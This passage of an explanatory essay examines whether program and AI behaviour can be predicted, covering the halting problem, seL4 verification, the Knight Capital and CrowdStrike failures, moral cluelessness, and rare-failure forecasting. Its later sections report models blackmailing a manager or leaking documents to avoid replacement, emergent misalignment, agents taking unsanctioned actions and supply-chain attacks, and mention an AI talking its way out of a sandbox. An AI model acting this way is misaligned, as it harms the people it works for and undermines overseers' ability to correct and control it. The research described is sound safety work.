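CSER is right that the theorem doesn't show that any particular machine is unpredictable. But a particular program can be very general. A web browser, for example, runs whatever code a website sends, and no method can tell for every website whether that code will halt. AI systems would also be much less useful if they could not run new code, which coding assistants do routinely.

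A better reply is that a machine can run any program and still limit what the program can do. A browser runs a website's code in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the user's files. If the code can't reach the files, we can know they are safe from it without knowing whether it halts. So the assumption that the machine can carry out a harmful operation matters at least as much as the assumption that it can run any program. Alfonseca and his co-authors could answer that a superintelligence might escape from any sandbox by persuading its operator to let it out. That may be true, but it is a claim about human psychology and does not follow from the halting problem.

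### Checkers that can output "don't know"

The proof applies only to harm checkers that must sort every program into safe or unsafe, so it doesn't rule out a checker that may also output "don't know". A checker that always outputs "don't know" is never wrong, but it is useless. A slightly better one might look for instructions that can delete files. It would output "safe" if the program has none, "unsafe" if the program's first instruction deletes a file, and "don't know" otherwise. People can keep improving such a checker, but Turing's result implies that if it is never wrong, there will always be some programs for which it outputs "don't know".

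Alfonseca and his co-authors concluded that people would at best have to accept a small but positive rate of error. But an operator can avoid errors by running only the programs that a checker of this kind marks "safe", which means turning away some harmless programs as well. How many depends partly on how people write their programs. A loop that repeats ten times is sure to end, whereas a loop that repeats until some condition is met may not. Programmers who use the first kind where they can will have fewer programs turned away.

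### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. It can find errors that tests miss. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the example of a program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Testing it with 4 and 2, and then with 8 and 16, runs every line of the code without a problem. But given 0 and −1, the program tries to divide −1 by 0, which is impossible.

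Their paper describes the verification of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines in the programming language C. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware, so an error in it can do almost any kind of damage. The researchers wrote one description of what each of the kernel's operations should do and a more detailed one of how it should do it. They then proved that the C code does only what the second description allows, and that the second allows only what the first allows. The C code therefore never does anything that the first description rules out.

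The proof makes no assumptions about the applications that run on the kernel, which may be well written, faulty or malicious. Later proofs showed that the kernel can stop one application from changing another's data without permission. This is the same kind of protection that the browser's sandbox provides, but here it has been proved. Nobody has to predict what an application will do to know that it can't tamper with another.

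According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found the kernel's verified code departing from its specification since researchers completed the proof in 2009. In that time, people have found small errors in every category of kernel code that the proofs leave out, such as the code that starts the kernel.

Klein and his co-authors wrote that they could predict "precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation" if their assumptions were true. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include that the hardware works correctly, that about 340 lines of low-level code are right, and that the kernel has started up properly. The proofs do not rule out secrets leaking through the timing of operations. In a more recent article, *seL4*, Heiser (2026) adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

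One of the assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a critical error that could crash the whole system on some 32-bit processors, including in verified versions. The error was in how the kernel managed the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The researchers had assumed, not proved, that this part worked correctly. Every earlier version had the error, so it had survived years of testing and use.

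The proof also took 11 person-years of work, not counting the development of general tools, and ran to 200,000 lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

AI is making such proofs easier to produce. In October 2026, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, described a project in which Anthropic's model Claude proved that 239 entry points (places where other programs can call a library's code) in 123 open-source software libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program checked the proofs. The results cover only programs that do one thing at a time, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

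But someone still has to write the specification, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, in an article on companies building AI systems to verify software. Stating mathematically that a program does not crash is fairly easy, but nobody knows how to state that it does not harm anyone, because that would require a mathematical description of people, what is bad for them and how the program's output might affect them. Heiser notes that even for a kernel, nobody can prove that a specification captures everything people expect, because those expectations are informal. A lending program could meet its specification and still treat applicants unfairly if the specification is unfair.

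### Real computers have limited memory

Turing's proof is about idealised computers that never run out of memory. Every real computer has a fixed amount, so the halting problem is solvable for it in principle. A computer's state at any moment is the complete pattern of 0s and 1s in its memory, including the record of which instruction comes next. If the computer receives no input and does nothing at random, each state determines the next. So if a state occurs twice, the computer will repeat the same cycle forever. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so a program that has run for 2ⁿ steps without halting must have repeated a state and will never halt.

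One kilobyte of memory, enough for a short email, holds 8,192 bits and so has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A computer that carried out a billion steps per second would need more than 10^2449 years to take that many steps. Many programs halt or start repeating themselves much sooner, but a program that treats its memory as one long number and keeps adding 1 to it will pass through almost every state before it does either.

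In practice people don't need to know what a program will do in 10^2449 years. They could run a copy in isolation for a month to find out what it will do in a month. But unless the copy ran faster than the original, they would learn the answer no sooner than by watching the original, and computer scientists have known since the 1960s that for some programs no method is much quicker than running them. An isolated copy also doesn't encounter the people and events that the original will. Alfonseca and his co-authors quote Turing, who wrote in 1950 that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency", largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. Wiener's worry that understanding will come too late therefore applies even to programs that are predictable in principle.

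### Predicting the result without the steps

The halting problem shows that it may be impossible to predict whether a program will ever stop, even when each of its steps is easy to work out. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, could not foresee its moves but had good reason to expect it to win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI safety that Yudkowsky helped to write, points out that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write a story about a person of greatly increased intelligence, his editor told him that nobody could.

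The article also describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down how likely you think each possible move is. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue would make you expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue had probably found something you missed, whereas you would take the same move from RandomBlue for a blunder. Your expectations differ because you know Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win.

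This kind of prediction depends on knowing the program's goal. If someone reversed the sign in Samuel's checkers program without telling its opponent, the opponent would confidently but wrongly expect it to try to win. The prediction also depends on the program being good enough to reach its goal, so it doesn't help much with a game between two equally strong programs.

A person can correctly predict a program's result without predicting the harm it will cause. Someone who knows that a chess program will win doesn't know whether it will sacrifice its queen. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have predicted that it would make as many bottles as possible, and still have gone bankrupt. A program's aim is a good guide to whether it will cause a harm only if the aim rules that harm out or the program has no means of causing it.

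*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives an example of the latter. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice doesn't need to know the program's goal, because it can only choose moves. If it could also edit files and send emails, it might be able to win without playing well, and the novice could no longer be so confident.

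### Programs that run all other programs

The extreme case is a program that runs every possible program. It takes turns, running one step of the first program, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. If it ran them one after another, it would get stuck on the first one that never halts. A programmer could write this in a few lines. Given unlimited time and memory, it would eventually carry out every harmful computation, though there is no general method for predicting when.

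*Computation Hazards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses harms that might come from very large amounts of computation. Its main example of a program that runs all others is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from 1964 that tests every program that could have produced the data. Some of those programs might simulate people in enough detail that they could suffer. Isolating the program in a sandbox would not help, because the harm would happen inside the computer. The concern depends on whether a simulated person can suffer, and one commenter doubted that simulating people is the same as creating them.

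Another commenter objected that no conceivable computer could get far enough through the list to matter, and the arithmetic supports this. A string of 300 bits is shorter than 40 characters of text, yet there are about 2 × 10^90 such strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that simulated a person would presumably be much longer. The post's author agreed that running most programs is unrealistic and said the case was mainly of philosophical interest. A practical version would have to select which programs to run, and the danger would depend on how it selected them.

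The post considers a filter that would pass a program only if the program certainly did not simulate a person. The filter can output "don't know", and it could easily pass a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100. But if the filter runs part of a program to find out whether that program simulates a person, the filter may simulate one itself.

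## Would the principle forbid ordinary software?

A program that runs every other program is a curiosity, but nobody can predict everything a web browser will do either, and billions of people use one. If the predictability principle implies that they are all acting wrongly, something must be wrong with the principle. This is the overbreadth objection. It is a reductio, an argument that rejects a claim because something absurd follows from it:

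1. It is wrong to run a program whose effects no one can predict or control.
2. No one can predict or control all the effects of a browser, an operating system or a trading program.
3. So it is wrong to run any of them.
4. But it is not wrong to run them.
5. So the principle, as stated, is false.

Step 2 is easy to defend. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for telling what the code on a website will do in a browser. A trading program's results depend on what other traders do, and some of them are reacting to it. People also run many programs, such as weather forecasting models, because they don't know what the output will be.

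Users can control a browser by closing it, as a defender of the principle might point out, but closing it doesn't take back a message it has sent or a password it has leaked. If "effects" means everything that follows from running the program, nobody controls all of a browser's effects, so even the lenient reading forbids it.

That leaves step 4. Perhaps people are too relaxed about ordinary software, which can do a lot of unexpected damage. Two of the best-documented cases are a trading failure in 2012 and a faulty security update in 2024.

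### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router began sending orders that no customer had placed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

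The old code, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

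When the market opened, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the code kept sending orders after it had traded all the shares that customers wanted. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

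Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble started, they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there as well.

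Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement of its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls on their automated trading.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends customers' computers small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

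CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the files, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, and the software on the computer, which supplied only 20. This made no difference for months because every earlier file, including those CrowdStrike used in testing, accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software never tried to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value. The software tried to read the missing piece, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking files before release didn't catch the mismatch because it was written on the mistaken assumption that the software would supply all 21.

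Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, including about $860 million for six airlines. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it has an interest in people taking them seriously, but its estimate also excludes smaller US companies and all companies outside the United States.

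CrowdStrike stopped sending the file fairly quickly, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows customers' machines back online.

Neither case shows that step 4 is false. Both involved ordinary programs that followed their instructions, and both failures came from mistakes the companies could have caught. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented Knight's failure. CrowdStrike has since added a test for each piece of information and a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. A ban on security software would also have left millions of computers open to attack. A good principle should therefore forbid running a router the way Knight did, but not running one at all.

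### Every act has distant effects

The overbreadth objection also applies beyond software. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people cannot foresee most of what follows from their actions. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* list his premise that an act that affects who will exist normally has enormous effects that nobody can trace. They add that many important acts affect who will exist directly, and a great many trivial ones do so indirectly. The effects people can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman used this as an argument against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, because it seems to leave consequentialists with no idea what to do.

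In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates how a trivial act can have such effects. Someone stops to help an old lady across the road, which slightly delays both of them and then the people they meet. If one of those people was going to conceive a child that day, a delay of a few seconds will probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who does different things and has different descendants. A browser update that makes pages load slightly faster would similarly change the timing of millions of people's days.

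Greaves points out that such effects reach more people with each generation rather than fading with time. We also can't assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose a gambler wins or loses £1 on each toss of a fair coin. After 100 tosses the gambler will on average be about £8 up or down, and after 10,000 tosses about £80. The wins and losses largely offset each other, but the gap between them still tends to grow.

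Greaves argues that the effects cancel out in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other, so the possibility of a dictator is no reason to do either. This relies on a form of the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, which can lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, for example, you could give it a 1/2 chance of being red (red or not red) or a much smaller one (red, blue, green and so on). Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle has limits. It still seems right for a coin you know nothing about, and for the old lady.

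She thinks cases are harder when people have reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects and don't know how to weigh them. Her example is paying for bed nets that prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments about whether that is good or bad. Many programs raise the same problem. Software that speeds up office work could give people more free time or put them out of work, and it would not be sensible to choose between the two forecasts by tossing a coin.

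Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, suggests that the two kinds of case usually differ in how the effects come about. Flicking a switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances. Helping the old lady leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other things happen in exactly the right way, so it is rather arbitrary to single out the help as the cause. This suggests that a principle about programs should be concerned with effects of the first sort, such as those of CrowdStrike's file, which would crash almost any Windows computer that had the right version of the software. But the distinction isn't enough on its own. Knight's loss depended on an unlikely series of mistakes over nine years, and it would be strange to disregard the loss for that reason.

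### The paralysis argument

Lenman's argument was aimed at consequentialists, but MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that their opponents are in a worse position. Most people who reject consequentialism think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, given the distant effects of everything we do, this leads to an absurd conclusion:

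1. Almost anything people do causes many distant harms and benefits, far more than they can foresee.
2. They have no more reason to expect benefits than harms.
3. The reason not to cause a harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit, and stronger than the reason to prevent an equal harm.
4. So the harms they may cause count for more than the benefits.
5. So they should do as little as possible.

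They compare ordinary life to rolling a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls gets $1. Most people who accept step 3 would refuse to roll. But someone who drives to the supermarket for milk is in much the same position, since they get a small benefit from a trip that will eventually cause some deaths and prevent others.

This matters because the predictability principle treats running a program differently from leaving it off. If a company doesn't run its payroll program, clerks have to do the work by hand, and nobody can predict the distant effects of that either. Someone who counts the unforeseeable effects of running the program but ignores those of leaving it off relies on something like step 3.

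The simplest reply, which MacAskill and Mogensen attribute to Lenman, is that people can ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. They answer that it is hard to say what "foresee" means here. It can't mean "know for certain", since that would excuse reckless behaviour. It can't mean "judge more likely than some fixed probability" either. Suppose pressing a button brings you a modest benefit but has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you should obviously reconsider pressing it.

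Another reply is that driving to the supermarket is fair to everyone because its distant effects are as likely to help any given person as to harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen respond by imagining a town with an ambulance controlled by AI. If the ambulance is carrying several patients who will die unless it hurries, its brakes will not work for a single pedestrian in its path. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Even so, MacAskill and Mogensen think most people who accept step 3 would say the town is not permitted to use it.

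Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a more careful version of this reply. On this view, when an action doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as anyone can tell, the distant effects of a trip to the supermarket don't raise anyone's risk, so they give the driver no special reason to stay at home. The ambulance is still a difficulty, but Unruh's view might allow for it, because the ambulance raises a particular pedestrian's risk when its brakes fail.

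MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, which is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this would not help. It argues that, by the same reasoning, anything that made a long human future more likely would almost certainly be wrong, presumably because a longer future contains more harm.

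Unruh's reply is the most useful for the predictability principle. An effect should count against running a program only if we have some reason to think running it makes the effect more likely. This excludes the possibility that a web page loading quickly leads to a dictator's birth, but it includes computer crashes and password thefts, even if nobody can say when they will happen or to whom.

### Narrower versions

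The principle as stated covers all effects, so we can first limit it to harm: it is wrong to run a program if nobody can predict or control the harm it does. This version permits a program that sorts a list of names. But it is not much of an improvement, because it still forbids chess engines, which people can use to cheat at times nobody can predict.

The next version ignores minor harms and replaces the forecast with the idea of bounded harm: it is wrong to run a program that might do serious harm unless someone can show in advance that the harm will stay below an acceptable limit. Suppose you give an AI agent a prepaid card with £100 on it. You may not know what the agent will buy, but you know it can't spend more than £100. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent you from showing this, because the limit comes from the card and would hold for any program. But the limit has to cover everything the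 program can do. If the agent can also send emails, it could give away a trade secret without spending any money.

This version is still too strict if the limit has to be built in. Nobody can prove a limit on the harm a security flaw in a browser might do, but developers can often fix a flaw before many criminals exploit it. Similarly, a learner driver has no built-in limit on the harm they might do, so the instructor has a brake pedal to stop the car. The final version therefore allows for intervention: it is wrong to run a program that might do serious harm unless someone can show in advance either that the harm will stay below an acceptable limit or that someone can stop it in time.

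| Program | All effects | Any harm | Serious harm with no built-in limit | Serious harm with neither a limit nor a timely stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program that displays a list of names | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Chess engine that can only choose moves | Forbids | Forbids, because people can cheat with it | Permits | Permits |
| Web browser | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, because a security flaw could cost any amount | Permits if developers can fix flaws before they do serious harm |
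| Automated trading system | Forbids | Forbids | Permits only with an enforced limit on what it can buy and sell | Permits with such a limit or a fast enough automatic stop |
| AI agent with access to payments and email | Forbids | Forbids | Permits only if the limits cover both payments and emails | Permits with such limits, or if a person approves each payment and email |
| **What the version gets wrong** | Forbids every program | Forbids useful programs because of trivial harms | Forbids useful programs that people could stop in time | Permits many small harms that add up to a large one |

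The mistake in the last column is fairly easy to correct. A billing program that overcharges 10 million people by £5 each does no serious harm to any of them, but it takes £50 million in total. The limit should apply to the total harm from all copies of a program, as well as to the harm to each person. Even then, the final version can permit a program that does the harm its operator intended, such as one that empties a stranger's bank account, if the operator could have stopped it in time. Stealing the money is wrong for a different reason, so a program can meet the standard and still be wrong to run.

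Knight's router fails the final version of the principle. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the router. The market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders once they exceed a limit set in advance, which is very close to a legal requirement of bounded harm. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router almost at once, and no human supervisor could have stopped it in time.

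The principle would also forbid CrowdStrike's update. The company withdrew the file, but by then it had crashed millions of computers. If the company had first sent the file to a few hundred computers and waited an hour, the harm would probably have stayed small. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages for this reason.

Releasing a program in stages limits the harm only if faults are likely to show up early. Knight had installed its new code over several days, but the switch that activated Power Peg was not in use until 1 August. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, and the version that supplied 20 pieces of information instead of 21 passed every stage in February without trouble.

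### Who sets the limit?

The final version depends on an acceptable limit, which somebody has to set. If the operator sets it, the limit may protect only the operator. Knight's $2 million limit applied to its own exposure and did not account for investors who bought at prices its router had pushed up. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses from CrowdStrike's update, and the companies that bore the rest had no say in how CrowdStrike released its files. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over when they receive the files.

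It would be better for the people at risk to set the limit, but there may be millions of them and they may disagree, so a regulator usually has to set it for them. The market access rule is a compromise in which brokers choose the figures, but the SEC can penalise them if their controls are not reasonable. This works fairly well where harm can be measured in money. It is much harder to set a limit on how many people a program may mislead or how much private information it may reveal.

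### How sure must they be?

Nobody can be certain that a limit will hold, so an operator needs some standard of confidence. MacAskill and Mogensen's button shows that this standard can't be the same for every program. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person is acceptable for some benefit. The same chance of killing a million people would mean one expected death, a million times as many. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the chance would have to be one in a trillion.

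Testing can't provide that much confidence. If a program runs 3 million times without failing, and the runs are independent and typical of how people will use it, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million runs. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a trillion runs would take 3 trillion runs without a failure. Even a good record can mislead if the tests are not typical. CrowdStrike trusted its July file partly because four earlier releases had gone well. Four successes would not be very surprising even if each release had a 50% chance of failing. They were also no evidence about the 21st piece of information, because none of the four releases used it.

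When the possible harm is very large, confidence has to come mainly from restricting what the program can do. But restrictions can fail too. CrowdStrike's program for catching bad files had an error of its own, and one of the assumptions behind the proofs about seL4 turned out to be false. The final version of the principle therefore has to require good evidence, and better evidence when more is at stake. If it required strict proof, it would again forbid ordinary software.

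### Is power the real problem?

A chess engine is unpredictable but harmless because it can only choose moves, while a program that opens a dam at noon is predictable and could kill a town. If a program is acceptable because of limits on what it can do, the principle may just be a warning about giving programs too much power rather than about unpredictability.

There is a lot of truth in this, but unpredictability also matters. Suppose two trading programs each control $3 billion. One follows a rule so simple that its operator can work out every order in advance. Nobody understands how the other chooses its orders. They have the same power, but it would be much more reasonable to run the first. If the second controlled only $100, hardly anyone would object to it. A program's power determines how much harm it could do, and being able to predict it gives us a reason to think it won't do that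 harm. The less we can predict what a program will do, the more we have to rely on limiting its power.

Like software, a bookkeeper may do things a company can't predict, so the company may require a second signature on large payments. We still think it is acceptable to employ bookkeepers. But software can repeat a mistake much faster, and in many more places, than a person can. A bookkeeper could not make 4 million mistakes before anyone worked out what was going on, and the mistakes would not happen in 8.5 million other offices on the same morning.

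## How far can the behaviour of today's AI systems be predicted?

Developers train a present-day AI model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its output matches examples or earns good ratings, rather than by writing out rules for it to follow. Nobody can yet read the finished weights well enough to work out what the model will do, so developers mostly run it many times and count what happens. This predicts common behaviour in familiar conditions fairly well, but it works much less well for rare behaviour and unfamiliar conditions, and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

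### Training that had unexpected results

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of examples so that it does a particular job better. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on insecure code, meaning code with flaws that an attacker could exploit. A follow-up paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was among the strongest in GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, which sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the aims of a model's developers or users.

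The team ran comparisons to narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The effect may depend on whether the examples look like the work of someone who means harm, though the comparisons don't prove this.

Before publishing, the team tested whether other researchers would have predicted the effect. The team showed these researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Rating a result on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the survey probably understates how unexpected the effect was.

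Researchers can easily reproduce the effect now that they know about it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of models fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance and sports. Each model was given 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different initial training, which had made some of them much better behaved. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

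Researchers can even predict some details of the misalignment. Some questions draw far worse answers than others, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity when it reads a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how well aligned its answers to that question will be afterwards.

Emergent misalignment was hard to predict in 2025 mainly because nobody had thought to look for it. A company that fine-tuned a coding assistant would have tested it on code and had no obvious reason to ask for its views on humanity. Anyone who fine-tunes a model today can easily run the extra tests, but these don't help predict the next effect of this kind, which nobody has thought of yet.

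In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Models from every developer sometimes committed harmful acts, such as blackmailing a manager or leaking documents, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary offices.

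In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. Mobile Europe reports that in 10 of 122 test runs agents took actions AISI had not intended, including some directed at real people and organisations.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs a model n times and it never fails. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the failure rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

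1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is therefore 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, the clean record is compatible with 300 failures a day. The 3 million clean runs mentioned earlier bring the bound to one in a million, or one failure a day. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that.

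The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A developer might reach 10,000 runs by asking 100 questions 100 times each. If the wording of a question determines whether the model fails, the test has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

### Forecasting rare failures

A count of failures doesn't distinguish between two models that both refuse a dangerous request when tested, even if one would comply once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured the chance of compliance for each query and used it to predict failures that had not yet happened.

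Researchers could often measure a very small chance of a harmful response without running the model millions of times. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so they could multiply the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful sentence to get the probability of the whole sentence. They then looked at how the chance of harm from the worst queries in a sample rises as the sample grows.

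In a made-up example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful sentence, and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts the exponent by a third again. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of about 2.7, a chance of 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 60. The real method fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries instead of relying on two. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

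Jones and his co-authors tested forecasts of how AI systems respond to requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the chance that the worst of 90,000 would produce a harmful answer, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance 86% of the time.

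Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, where the harm can still be very unlikely even if the forecast is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

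A more realistic test used whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, instead of the probability of one sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast whether unusual standing instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 on questions where no instruction in the sample had produced the bad choice. The questions were multiple-choice, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model might behave differently when its answers are open-ended.

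The total risk from many queries can be high even if each one is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%.

The researchers tested the method over increases of up to 1,000 times, from hundreds of queries to hundreds of thousands, but the public sends popular models billions of queries a day. They expect the method to work at that scale, though nobody has checked.

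Having examples of a rare failure before it happens to a user would help. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic responses that show a chosen behaviour, such as swearing or switching language. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which runs the model until it has produced some examples and then trains a copy to produce more. The baseline takes a lot of computation for the rare behaviours that matter most. If a behaviour occurs once in a million responses, finding each example takes a million responses on average.

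### When real use differs from the test

These methods assume that real queries are like the test queries. Suppose that people use the model a million times a day, that 1% of those uses are of a kind the test left out, and that the model always fails on them. The table shows how many failures a day could then occur even though the test found none.

| Clean test runs | Failures a day, if real use is like the test | Failures a day, if 1% of real use is of an untested kind |
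|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 39,700 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 10,300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

More testing reduces the numbers in the middle column almost to zero, but those in the last column never fall below 10,000. The developer can't look up the untested share, because if they could list the situations they had missed, they would test them.

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for queries that make the system fail. An attacker may use a flaw every time, even if an ordinary user would meet it only once in a billion queries. Jones and his co-authors did not study attackers, and they note that attackers can change their queries in response to the model.

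Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in 2026, show how much a prediction can depend on the choice of test. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope users have authorised. AISI found that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software the target relies on. Both findings may be correct, because they come from different situations, but either one alone would give a buyer a poor idea of what to expect.

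### Waymo's record

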